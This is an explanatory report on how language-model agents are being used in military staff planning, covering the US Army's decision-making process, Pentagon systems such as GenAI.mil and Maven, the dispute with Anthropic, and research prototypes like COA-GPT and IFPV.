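# Language model agents in military staff planning and the retention of human judgment

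## What does a military staff do, and where does a language model agent fit?

A military staff is the group of officers who gather information, draft plans and write orders for a commander. In the US Army, every battalion (several hundred soldiers), brigade (a few thousand) and division (ten thousand or more) has a staff. Most of what a staff produces is text, including estimates of the enemy, lists of tasks, proposed plans and orders. Armed forces have begun to give some of that writing to language models, the software behind chatbots, and to agents, which are language models with the tools and instructions to carry out tasks with several steps. The commander is still responsible for the plan. When software has drafted most of the staff's papers, how much of the commander's own judgment remains in the plan depends a good deal on how the headquarters works.

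The software appeals to headquarters that are short of time and people. General Christopher LaNeve, the U.S. Army's vice chief of staff, writes in the foreword to the Army's *How the Army Fights* (2026) that constant observation and growing lethality leave less time for decisions. He adds that judgment matters and that war remains a human contest. The Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on planning for large-scale combat, reports that division staffs struggle to fill their planning cells. Battalions have people, but they lack experience. The Army's *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* describes the usual result, in which one officer plans the movement of the troops and everyone else adds modest contributions that do not fit together.

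### Inside a headquarters

The commander is in charge, and a chief of staff (an executive officer in brigades and battalions) runs the staff. According to *Staff Positions* (2014), the chief of staff directs the staff's tasks, and the heads of the main sections are responsible to the chief for their broad fields.

The U.S. Army's 1997 manual *Staff Organization and Operations* numbers the personnel section 1, intelligence 2, operations 3 and logistics 4. Those numbers are still used, and a plans section, number 5, now works on operations that have not yet begun. Personnel officers count who is fit to fight and estimate losses and replacements. Intelligence officers draw map overlays that show where vehicles can move, and they describe the enemy's most likely and most dangerous plans. The operations section decides which unit goes with which headquarters, and writes and sends out the orders.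 Logistics officers work out fuel, ammunition, food and repair.

Each staff section keeps a running estimate, a file of the current facts and assumptions in its field. The U.S. Army's *Staff Reference Guide Volume I* (2020) gives a logistics example in which a brigade holds 200,000 gallons of fuel. The staff deduces that the brigade can manoeuvre for only another 24 hours. It recommends requesting 400,000 more gallons and setting a line beyond which the brigade will not advance, in case the fuel does not arrive. In much staff work, as in this example, the figure is easy to get and the skill lies in working out what the commander should do about it.

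### Seven steps and one river

The military decision-making process (MDMP) is the US Army's seven-step method for turning a mission into an order. The 1997 manual already had the same seven steps. The Army kept them in *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), then moved them to its current planning manual, *Planning and Orders Production* (2022). The 2020 guide describes the early steps substep by substep, and they are easiest to follow in a small invented case.

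Suppose a division orders one of its brigades to defend a river crossing. There is a bridge at a small town and a ford a few kilometres upstream. The brigade has ten companies of fighting troops, each with one or two hundred soldiers, and the enemy should arrive in 36 hours.

The first step is *receipt of mission*. The commander normally leaves at least two-thirds of the available time to subordinate units, so the brigade staff has 12 hours to plan and the battalions have 24 to make their own plans and dig in. The step ends with a first warning order, a short notice that gives the type of operation, the place and a rough timeline so that the battalions can start to move.

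In *mission analysis* the staff searches the division's order for tasks. Some are stated, such as holding the bridge, and others the staff has to infer, such as clearing civilian traffic off the approach road. The staff also separates facts from assumptions. For example, it can only assume that tanks cannot use the ford until an engineer has measured the water. It then writes a problem statement and a mission statement, which gives the who, what, when, where and why of the operation. The commander adds an intent, typically three to five sentences on the purpose, the key tasks and the end state, and says which options the staff should and should not explore. A second warning order gives the battalions the approved mission and the intent. By the guide's rule of thumb, these first two steps take about a third of the planning time, or about four hours here.

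*Course of action development* produces the candidate plans. A course of action (COA) states who does what, where, when and why. It must be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and clearly different from the rest, or the staff rejects it. The staff also calculates how many troops each task needs, using the guide's table of historical minimum ratios. A force in prepared positions should face no more than three times its own strength, and a force in hasty positions no more than two and a half times. If intelligence expects 24 enemy companies at the bridge, a prepared defence needs eight of the brigade's ten companies, which leaves two for the ford and a reserve. A hasty defence needs all ten. Saving planning time can therefore free two companies if the battalions use that time to dig in.

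That prepared defence on the bank is course A. Course B puts six companies on the bank to delay the enemy and holds four back to strike whatever gets across. According to the table, a delaying force can face six times its number and a counterattack needs only equal strength, so course B also works on paper if no more than four enemy companies are over the river when the reserve moves. This step produces a written statement and a sketch for each course.

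In *course of action analysis*, or wargaming, officers play out each course of action move by move against the enemy's likely responses. They record the results in a synchronisation matrix, a table showing what each unit does at each stage of the fight.

*Course of action comparison* ends in a decision matrix, which scores the courses against criteria the commander approved during mission analysis. The guide's examples are casualties, the hours the enemy needs to reach a given line, and the number of changes to the brigade's organisation. Suppose course A does better on time and simplicity, and course B does better on casualties. With equal weights, A wins two points to one. If the commander gives casualties triple weight, B wins three to two.

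At *course of action approval*, the commander picks a course, alters one or sends the staff back to work. The staff then sends the battalions a third warning order so they know what is coming. During *orders production*, the staff turns the chosen course into the operation order, the document that sets out what subordinate units must do.

Headquarters in charge of several services use the joint planning process. It follows much the same steps but starts at a higher level, with what the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe as a continuous dialogue between the commander and higher authorities.

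The ratios in the river case allowed both courses, and the scores changed with the weights. Vincenzo Gallitelli (2025), an Italian Army major, discusses this limit of numbers in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. He accepts that force ratios are useful, citing a database of 752 battles, but objects that they leave out morale, leadership and the enemy's reaction, and that the figures themselves may be corrupt. His main example is the Vietnam War, in which the Pentagon measured progress by enemy dead. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and in a later study only 2 percent of American commanders considered it a good measure. The Army's guide also calls comparisons of combat power "subjective at best", and its three-to-one figure gives the defender only slightly better than even odds.

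### What the commander keeps

Doctrine divides this labour between the commander and the staff. Staff officers propose the problem statement, the mission statement, the criteria for comparing courses of action and the short list of things the commander most needs to know. The commander approves or changes all of these, issues the intent, chooses the course of action and accepts the risk. The U.S. Army states that "identifying, mitigating, and accepting risk is a function of command".

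Commanders of brigades and smaller units write their own intent, but in a larger headquarters with several plans in progress, the staff may draft it for the commander to edit. The decisive operation is the one that directly accomplishes the mission. Planners place it on the sketch, but they take its task and purpose from a mission statement that the commander has approved.

Real headquarters often fall short of this. The U.S. Army's *Planning*, a paper on preventable faults in the process, describes commanders who are often absent while their staffs plan and who do not always give guidance when doctrine requires it. It also describes staffs that jump to courses of action after a cursory mission analysis. Any comparison between machine-drafted and human planning should consider this ordinary, hurried practice as well as the process in the manual.

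### Language models and agents

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next. Engineers train it on an enormous body of writing and then train it further to follow instructions. Its output depends on the patterns it learned in training and on the text available to it at the time. The context window is the most text it can use at once, including the instructions, any documents and its own output so far. If the annex with the bridge's load limit is outside the window, it can't affect the draft.

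The common remedy is retrieval, in which software searches a document store for passages that bear on the task, such as the doctrinal definition of a delay or last week's river survey, and puts them into the window. Retrieval also helps against hallucination, which is fluent output that is false or has no source. A hallucinated load limit for the bridge would appear in no engineer's report, yet it would read just like the correct figures around it. Retrieval gives an officer a passage to check the figure against, but errors are still possible because a model can misstate a passage in its window.

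An officer using a chat model asks a question, reads the answer and decides what to ask next. An agent is instead given a role, reference material, tools and a whole task. If the task is the mission analysis for the river defence, the model first requests a search of the division's order. Ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the model's context window. The model then requests a route calculation, drafts a task list, compares the list with the order, and continues in this way until it returns a finished briefing. A headquarters can also run several agents together, with one acting as the intelligence officer and another as the enemy.

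The officer sees every answer in the chat but may see only the briefing from the agent. By then the software has already treated the ford as impassable, marked one task as essential and left another out. The officer can ask for a record of those steps, but reviewing it uses up some of the time the agent saved.

Every step of the MDMP ends in a document, so an agent could in principle write a draft at any step. Such drafts would fit existing doctrine, since nearly everything the staff writes is a proposal until the commander approves it. Gallitelli examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates courses of action, and wants doctrine, organisation and training to change along with such tools. Hochfellner (2026), in *Operational Art In The Digital Age*, accepts that AI can support and even emulate parts of planning at the level of command between strategy and tactics, but warns against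 relying on it uncritically. Agents are also entering the routine work of the personnel branch. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon ready to deploy Salesforce AI agents for admin tasks*, reported Salesforce's statement that the Defense Department and the Army's Human Resources Command had approved its agents for missions with sensitive information.

### Judgment, and how it goes wrong

Human judgment in planning means framing the problem, choosing between options and accepting risk, with enough time and knowledge to do so. Framing comes first and is easy to overlook. If the division wants the enemy off the road behind the river for two days, course B may serve. If it wants the bridge intact for its own attack next week, a battle around the bridge could be the worst outcome, and the staff should perhaps draw up a course C. The staff can't learn this from a table of ratios; someone has to ask why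 the division cares about the crossing. The choice between A and B then depends on the weights, and whoever picks B accepts that enemy troops will be on the near bank for some hours. The definition includes time and knowledge because a colonel who has only two minutes and a summary can approve a plan but can't judge it.

Automation bias means following a machine's advice when it is wrong, as when an operations officer accepts the agent's incorrect claim that tanks cannot use the ford. It also means failing to act because the machine gave no prompt, as when an officer never thinks about the ford because the briefing left it out. Algorithm aversion is the opposite: rejecting a machine's advice when it is right, as when an officer throws out a correct fuel calculation because a program did it.

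Both terms assume that someone can tell whether the advice was right. Advice about fuel is simple to check, but advice about defending a river may be impossible to check even afterwards, because the brigade carries out one plan and never learns how the others would have gone. This is one reason researchers who study deference often use narrower tasks with a known answer.

Anchoring means staying too close to the first proposal one has seen. A forceful major can cause it in a whole staff without any agent, but an agent makes it easier to have a complete, well-written course of action in the second hour, before anyone has thought of an alternative. The MDMP has long contained some protection against anchoring. The courses of action must differ significantly from one another, and separate teams may work on them. The staff also settles its criteria before comparing the courses, which the U.S.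 Army expressly recommends as a way to remove a source of bias.

### Where planning meets weapons

Planning support produces documents for people to read, debate and sign, whereas a weapon system finds and strikes targets. Target selection lies on the boundary between the two, and the MDMP extends to that boundary. Mission analysis produces a list of high-value targets, the assets that the enemy commander most needs; at the river, the enemy's bridging equipment would come near the top. The commander's planning guidance covers priority targets and the list of places that nobody may strike, and the Army's guide treats targeting as a process that staffs integrate with planning. An agent that drafts an ordinary mission analysis will therefore name kinds of things to destroy. That is still planning, because officers have yet to decide what to attack, when and with what. Once software selects a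 particular bridging vehicle at a particular grid reference and proposes attacking it, its output has become part of the use of a weapon, and the officer may have little left to judge except whether to approve the attack.

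## Which armed forces use language models in their headquarters, and for what?

Most public information about language models in headquarters concerns the United States. By September 2026 more than half of the Pentagon's three million personnel had used GenAI.mil, its general chat service. More than 100,000 were using the Maven Smart System, a map-based command system that can run language models on classified networks. The Pentagon has also announced Thunderforge and Agent Network, two sets of agents for its regional commands, but has published little about how staffs use them. NATO has bought a version of Maven, and there is less evidence about other forces. Nearly all the published figures are counts of users or accounts, so they give little idea of how often officers draft plans with the software.

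### GenAI.mil

The Pentagon opened GenAI.mil to service members, civilian employees and contractors in December 2025, with Google's Gemini as its first model. James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary of defense, said that before then about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI, some of it built in military laboratories (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). On 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added xAI's Grok and ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

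A user types a question or uploads files and gets text back. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists retrieval from the user's own documents, web search and a "deep research" function among the features. The Pentagon intends ChatGPT Mil for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. Users can also save a custom version with instructions for a repeated task, such as filling in travel forms.

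A superior gives approval outside the software, by signing the resulting paper. There may be a firmer rule for sensitive subjects. Raw Story's *Explosive leak reveals shocking new use of AI in Trump's Pentagon* cites an anonymous official who said that a list of dos and don'ts came with the launch, and that it told users not to rely on the tool for decisions about attribution, targeting or threat evaluation "without human validation". That phrase could mean anything from a full check to a glance, and the account is second-hand and from a single source.

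The models on GenAI.mil are approved for sensitive unclassified data but not for classified data. This limits their use in planning, because a brigade's real order to defend a river would usually be classified. An officer can use the service to look up doctrine, prepare an unclassified exercise or tidy a supply request, but can't paste in a classified order. Mazol said in September that the department would extend frontier models (the most capable available) to its secret and top-secret networks. Officers could then enter the order, the intelligence estimate and the draft plan into the same kind of chat window.

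Officials have given conflicting figures for the number of users. In June, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that 1.5 million people were using AI "every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). Mazol said in September that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil at all and that about 500,000 used it nearly every day. The number of prompts fits Mazol's account better. CDO Magazine reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts in late May. That is about 44 prompts per user since December, or about two a week for someone who had joined at the start. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) appeared two days after Mazol spoke. Its figure conflicts with his total of 1.7 million unless the two officials were counting different things. Mazol's figure of 500,000 regular users is probably the best guide to how many people have made the service part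 of their work.

Those users can also build agents. A senior official put the number of agents at 100,000 in April, and by late June the Department of War, as the Pentagon has called itself since a 2025 executive order, was reporting hundreds of thousands. These totals don't distinguish agents that fill in travel forms from agents that draft mission analyses. Collins (2026), in *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation*, reported that a Pentagon team was also streamlining workflows for fighting units, including the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps.

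An intelligence security official in the department told Defense One (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*) that keeping track of how every agent performs is a major challenge and that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. The official was also enthusiastic about letting people build their own agents. In a headquarters, a commander could then receive a fuel estimate from an agent that one captain wrote in an afternoon and nobody else has examined.

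### The Maven Smart System

Maven is closer to the commander's decisions. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, and Palantir's Maven Smart System grew out of it. The system now combines those detections with satellite images, troop records and supply data (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*). CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* lists generative AI as one of six basic capabilities. The others include computer vision, target management and "AI-enabled deliberate planning and execution". An officer may therefore use Maven all day without reading any text written by a language model.

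CSIS, a Washington research institute, also describes the Pentagon's public demonstrations of how the system is used for targeting. The user selects an object that the software has detected and looks at the aircraft or other weapons within reach. The software compares them by time to strike, distance and fuel. The user then chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result through surveillance feeds. A person gives the order, but who may give it depends on the headquarters and its rules, and the software has already narrowed the choice. Planning and logistics users work from the same data, but there are fewer public demonstrations of what they see.

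Maven grew from about 50,000 users in January 2026 to more than 100,000 in September, Mazol said in Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). He linked the increase to the war against Iran. By March the system was in use at every combatant command, the large headquarters that each run American operations in a region or a field such as transport. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department that month to make Maven a program of record, which gives it stable funding. In 2025 the Pentagon had raised the ceiling on Palantir's contract to nearly $1.3 billion through 2029. The Marine Corps told its organisations that from 1 October 2026 they must provide accounts for authorised people at every level.

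Both the uses and the number of users have grown. *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026), a report on remarks by the Pentagon's chief AI officer, adds logistics, readiness and budgeting to the list. Stanley also said that Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A single system saves staff from copying figures between programs. It may also remove a check, because officers would no longer see when two systems gave different figures for a unit's strength.

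### The war with Iran

The most consequential reported use of a language model by a headquarters was in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran that began in early 2026. Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, used Anthropic's Claude through Maven to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), which relies on Washington Post reporting. CBS News's sources described such use of Claude and other AI programs only as likely. Stanley said in September that Maven helped the military strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

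It is hard to know how much of this Claude did. "Generate and prioritise" could mean that a language model picked sites out of raw intelligence, or that image recognition and earlier human analysis had found the sites and the model sorted them and wrote up the entries. These jobs call for very different amounts of judgment. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that misunderstandings about AI's role in the strikes obscure a deeper question about how much deliberation modern militaries are giving up for speed.

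The pace puts some limits on what human approval could have involved. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If ten officers had shared them equally and worked without a break, each would have had about 14 minutes per target. With fifty officers, it would have been over an hour. Officers may also have reviewed many of the targets before the war began. An outsider can't tell from the strike totals whether Central Command's officers exercised judgment or merely signed off on the list. That would require knowing how many people checked it, what information they had and how often they rejected a target.

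### Agents for the regional commands

Thunderforge is the American programme aimed most directly at the work of a planning staff. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, announced it in March 2025 with a prototype contract for Scale AI. Anduril and Microsoft were partners, and the first users were to be the Indo-Pacific and European commands. Both commands plan campaigns across regions, so a typical task would be dividing ships, aircraft and supplies among several operations. Planners give the agents a task and data, and the agents draft and compare options using simulations. Under the announced design, people oversee the work and a commander must approve the plan.

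The Pentagon announced Agent Network on 25 June 2026. Its agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds", according to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*. The Pacific, Southern and European commands are partners, and Palantir and the smaller Lumbra are among the suppliers. The announcement was mostly about targeting, but MeriTalk lists operational planning among the intended uses. The Pentagon says the network does not select or strike targets on its own and commanders remain in charge of every decision.

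A planner who opens Thunderforge has already decided that there is a problem to work on. Agent Network's scan helps determine which developments reach the commander at all. If the scan ranks enemy engineers at the ford as routine, the commander could reject every option and still never hear of them, unless someone in the intelligence section still reviews the material the agents passed over.

Agent Network was not yet proven in service last summer. The Pentagon described it as "launched", but promised in the same release to test and evaluate it throughout development and fielding. The network is one of seven "pace-setting projects" that were due to hold first demonstrations by July. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed that deadline and said nothing about the projects' status.

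### The dispute with Anthropic

While Central Command was reportedly using Claude in the war, the Pentagon was trying to remove it because of a dispute with Anthropic over contract terms. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or in lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to be free to use them for any purpose its leaders considered lawful. Planning staffs stood to lose the model too, although drafting a plan to defend a river crossing would have broken neither of Anthropic's limits.

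On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the government exclude a firm from defence contracts. The department formally notified Anthropic on 4 March, cancelled its contracts and barred other contractors from using it as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. It also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, which the company's lawyers called a contradiction. The Pentagon may simply have needed to keep the model running during a war until it had a replacement.

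Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude's design to stop it performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude.

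On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, written on 20 November, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree, since it had reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. As of the start of December 2026, the litigation is unfinished and the removal is lawful under the Washington ruling.

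The Pentagon began moving away from Anthropic without waiting for the courts. On 1 May it raised the number of frontier AI suppliers cleared for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. By 10 September the department had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work off Anthropic, according to Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*. A day later Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that it expected to finish within weeks. Even if Anthropic wins in court, many headquarters will have rebuilt their work around other models by then.

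### When a headquarters loses its model

A military can switch to another supplier's language model and keep much of a system like Maven, including the map, the data and the document store, which the new model can read. The staff's knowledge of the old model's mistakes is harder to carry over.

Suppose the brigade at the river has used an agent through several exercises to pull tasks out of the division's orders. The operations officer has noticed that it finds every stated task but tends to miss the inferred ones, so a captain always checks for those. After the agent is switched to a new model, it may be better at finding inferred tasks but worse at reading the table that shows which company is attached to which battalion. If nobody finds this out, the captain will keep checking for inferred tasks and miss the errors from the table. The agent's instructions may also need rewriting, because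 wording that made one model cite its sources may not have the same effect on another.

Testing would catch some of this. A staff could keep a set of old orders for which experienced officers have agreed the correct task list, and run each new model on them before relying on it. That takes people and time, and Kane and Chaudhry found no increase in the Pentagon's evaluation infrastructure, workforce or legal capacity to match its jump from one supplier to eight. They also point to a June 2026 presidential memorandum that required reliable and controllable AI but named no office to ensure it and directed no money to the work.

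Frequent changes of model are also official policy. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for adopting frontier models within 30 days of their release, and the June memorandum repeated the one-month deadline. An official told Vincent that the department wants to avoid "vendor lock", meaning dependence on one company. This is a sensible precaution after a year in which a contract dispute could take away a model during a war. But staffs will have to relearn their tools often, perhaps several times during one officer's posting. Kane and Chaudhry think operators will learn to distrust and bypass models with untested faults. An overworked staff could just as easily transfer its trust in the old model to the new one because the screen looks the same.

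### Other armed forces

NATO bought its own version of Maven from Palantir in March 2025 for Allied Command Operations, the headquarters that runs the alliance's military operations. NATO said the package included language models and was meant for intelligence, targeting, planning and faster decisions. Its inputs and outputs are broadly the same as the American system's. A multinational headquarters has an extra difficulty because it can only give the software data that member states are willing to share, and a gap in that data may look like an absence of enemy forces.

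Britain's Ministry of Defence announced a partnership with Palantir in September 2025 that included planning and targeting. This was an agreement to develop and buy capabilities, so it is better evidence of intent than of daily use by British staffs.

The best-known Israeli case concerns intelligence. Journalists in Israel and Britain reported in March 2025 that Unit 8200, the military's signals intelligence unit, had been training a language model on intercepted Arabic conversations. Analysts would ask it about the people under surveillance and get written answers. The journalists could not establish whether the unit had put it into service. Israel's better-known targeting programs are mainly other kinds of software, so their use in Gaza shouldn't count as evidence that language models were drafting plans there.

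The same caution applies to Ukraine. Its Delta system gives commanders a shared map of the battlefield, and connected software detects vehicles in drone video. Command posts make heavy wartime use of this AI, but it is image recognition, so a brigade could depend on it every hour while its officers write every order themselves.

Public evidence about China consists largely of research papers and procurement notices. In a June 2024 paper, researchers from institutes that included the army's Academy of Military Science described ChatBIT, a model they had adapted from an early version of Meta's Llama. They trained it further on military dialogue so that it could answer questions and support operational decisions. In 2025, units of the People's Liberation Army issued tenders for systems built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. These documents are good evidence that researchers built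 a model and that military units wanted to buy such systems, but not that any headquarters uses them. An exercise report that named the tool, the staff section using it and the officer who approved its output would be much stronger evidence of use.

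## How does an agent turn orders and doctrine into a course of action?

To draft a course of action, an agent needs the order, some doctrine, a description of the ground and the forces, and instructions about what to produce. COA-GPT, a program from the US Army's research laboratory, took all of this in one prompt and returned a plan within seconds. Goecks and Waytowich tested it in a video game (*COA-GPT*, 2024). Later systems split the work into more steps, largely to catch mistakes that would go unnoticed with a single prompt.

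### COA-GPT

The mission in the test was to cross a river from west to east, destroy the enemy and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. COA-GPT received the mission as a sentence of text, along with a short description giving the names and coordinates of four bridges and a data file listing every unit on both sides with its type and position. One version of COA-GPT also received a satellite image with the units drawn on it. The doctrine was five sentences long. It named the forms of manoeuvre and the main offensive and defensive tasks but didn't define them, so the model, a version of GPT-4, had to rely on its training for the definitions.

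The program returned each plan in a fixed format, with a name, a short argument that the plan met the doctrinal tests, and one command for every friendly unit. The only two kinds of command were to move to a point, fighting whatever the unit met on the way, and to attack a particular enemy unit. Software then drew the plan as arrows on a map for a person to review.

A fixed format makes a plan easy for other software to run but limits what the plan can contain. COA-GPT could not have produced course B at the river, because it had no command for holding four companies back until the enemy had crossed.

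Reviewers sent comments in ordinary English and COA-GPT revised the plan. To keep the test fair, Goecks and Waytowich used the same two comments every time. The first was to attack the enemy's aviation with both friendly aviation units. The second was to send only the scouts to one of the bridges and split the remaining ground units into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit. COA-GPT followed both instructions, but a person had supplied a good part of the tactics in the revised plan.

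The researchers adapted the game StarCraft II so that its units stood for tanks, infantry and aircraft. Sixteen friendly units faced 17 enemy units, most of which waited in fixed positions near the crossings. A side earned ten points for each unit it got over a bridge and for each enemy unit it destroyed. It lost ten points for each of its own units destroyed and for each retreat back over a bridge. The researchers generated five plans with each version of the program and ran every plan ten times.

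Even without feedback, the text-only version of COA-GPT scored higher on average than programs trained by reinforcement learning, which learn by playing the same scenario repeatedly. The best of those programs needed 112,000 simulated battles. The version that also received the image only matched the reinforcement learning programs until reviewers commented on its plans. After feedback, the best version scored 3.4 percent below a human expert.

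COA-GPT did worse on casualties. It lost more friendly units than the other methods did, while the human expert lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that this is because COA-GPT gave each unit a single command at the start, whereas the expert and the reinforcement learning programs could react throughout the battle. The scoring also understated the difference. A unit that crossed a bridge, destroyed one enemy unit and then died still earned ten points, so a plan could lose many units and still score close to the expert. A commander who gave casualties triple weight might have rejected such a plan.

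### Loading the order and the doctrine

A prompt can easily hold five sentences of doctrine, but it may not have room for a division's order, its annexes, and the manuals a staff relies on. Most headquarters agents therefore depend on retrieval.

Dantas, Cunha and Dietzsch (2026), in *Offline Multimodal Large Language Models for Decision Support in Air Operations*, describe a retrieval system for the Brazilian Air Force that runs on one workstation with no internet connection. The software cuts the manuals into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. It deletes duplicates, writes captions for diagrams and reads the labels inside them. It then turns each piece into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and stores the list with the title and page number. When an analyst asks a question, the software finds the 20 pieces whose numbers are closest to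 the question's. A slower program compares each of the 20 directly with the question and passes at most the best five to the language model. The page numbers let the analyst trace the answer to the manual.

Cutting a document into pieces can separate the heading "tracked vehicles" from the row with the bridge's load limit. The agent may then find the limit with no indication of which vehicles it applies to. Overlap between the pieces makes this less likely.

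*RAGalyst* (Gao, Pham and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a model goes wrong when it answers questions using passages retrieved from US Army manuals. It tested a small OpenAI model on 500 questions, which were easy because software had written each one from a single passage. In 5 percent of cases the search failed to rank the right passage high enough. In 11 percent the model had the passage but didn't extract the answer. In 6.6 percent the answer conflicted with the retrieved text, and in 2.6 percent it contained invented facts, though one answer could have several of these faults. Today's larger models probably do better. Still, more of the errors came after the search than from it, so an officer who checks only that the agent cited the right page would miss many of them. Retrieving more text doesn't reliably help. Another small model was usually most accurate with three to five passages,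 and extra ones distracted it.

An agent adds a further problem because it uses its own output as input. *SoK* (2026), a review of retrieval by agents, describes how a false statement at one step can carry over into later searches and reasoning. Suppose the agent at the river invents a 40-tonne limit for the bridge. It may then send the tanks by another route and move the reserve to match. The finished plan will be internally consistent but based on the invented limit.

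One defence is to make the agent justify each answer so that an officer can check it, but this takes time. The Brazilian system answered eight of ten questions about a manual correctly in 7.1 minutes when it gave only the letter of each answer. Four experienced analysts averaged 26.5 minutes, and three of them got every question right. When the system added a few lines of justification, its score stayed the same but it took 20.3 minutes, which removed most of its time advantage over the analysts. A smaller model fell from seven correct answers to five when it had to justify them.

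Staffs can also organize the material before giving it to the agent. For a wargame in November 2025, officers at the Army's Command and General Staff College entered every friendly task in a spreadsheet whose first column always gave the phase, grid square, unit, task and purpose. They laid a lettered and numbered grid over the map because language models are poor at working out positions. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* reports that the agent still lost track of the game when it reached the limit of its 128,000-token context window, and officers had to enter the background again. In the U.S. Army's *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, instructors say the wargame took little more than a week to create. A staff could build something similar before a deployment, but a week leaves little time to test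 it for failures.

### Instructions and the division of labour

Errors in an agent's instructions are easy to miss. COA-GPT's prompt allowed two commands, but the sample plan in the same prompt used a third, a plain move. A model may follow the example instead of the rule.

With long instructions, one model also has to do several jobs at once, so many newer designs give the jobs to separate agents. *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making* (2026), written for the Brazilian armed forces, describes a coordinating agent that splits up a request and hands the parts to specialists. Each specialist can reach only certain tools and data. This limits the harm a faulty agent can do, but the logistics agent may lack the one intelligence report showing that its supply route is unusable, so the coordinator has to notice the conflict.

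IFPV, a system from Zhengzhou University in China, divides the planning of an air attack on a defended command centre. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, gave it four parts:

- Pathfinder proposes several routes.
- Analyst estimates the chance of success, the likely losses and the time for each route.
- Planner turns the routes and estimates into timed actions for every aircraft.
- Validator, which is ordinary rule-checking software, looks for breaches such as impossible timing or too little ammunition, and returns them to Planner for repair.

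Huang and colleagues compared IFPV with a single language model that wrote the whole plan in one step. IFPV's plans succeeded in 86 percent of simulated attacks, and the single model's succeeded in 72 percent. The 19.4 percent improvement in mission success that they report is this 14-point difference relative to the single model's rate. Average losses fell from 2.28 aircraft to 1.33, a 41.7 percent reduction. Both results come from attacks on a simple opponent that did not try to predict the attackers' movements.

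The researchers also removed the agents one at a time. Success fell to 77 percent without Analyst, 73 percent without Planner, and 65 percent without Pathfinder. The last rate was lower than the single model's. Dividing the work evidently helps only if the parts fit together, and here the other agents could not make up for a poor choice of routes.

*Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, by the South Korean researchers Park, Shim and Kim (2026), proposes a system whose division of labour follows doctrine. A language model begins the mission analysis by extracting the stated tasks from the higher headquarters' order and suggesting the inferred ones. Fairly simple rules define the area of operations and its main features. Other models read images and video, and a generative model estimates where unseen enemy units are likely to be, based on the enemy's doctrine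 and the terrain. The software then generates options, wargames them and recommends one, with an explanation.

Park and colleagues reject a single model that goes straight from raw data to a plan, because a commander needs to see the basis of each decision. If the recommendation at the river looks odd, the staff can check whether the problem came from the task list, the enemy map or the wargame. That is a good argument for following the MDMP, although the design is still an untested proposal. One weak point is the enemy map, which shows sighted units in solid lines and estimated ones in dashed lines, while a simulator needs a position for every unit. Unless the staff runs the simulator with several different estimates, estimated positions will carry the same weight as sighted ones.

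### Checking the plan

Checking a plan against rules can show that it breaks a limit. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a July 2025 game at the Army War College in which a language model's first proposal looked valid but ignored the limits on resources. The players realised the mistake only thirty minutes into play. A rule checker like IFPV's could have caught it if someone had entered the limits. But a plan can obey every rule and still fail against an enemy who fights back, and testing for that requires a wargame or a simulator.

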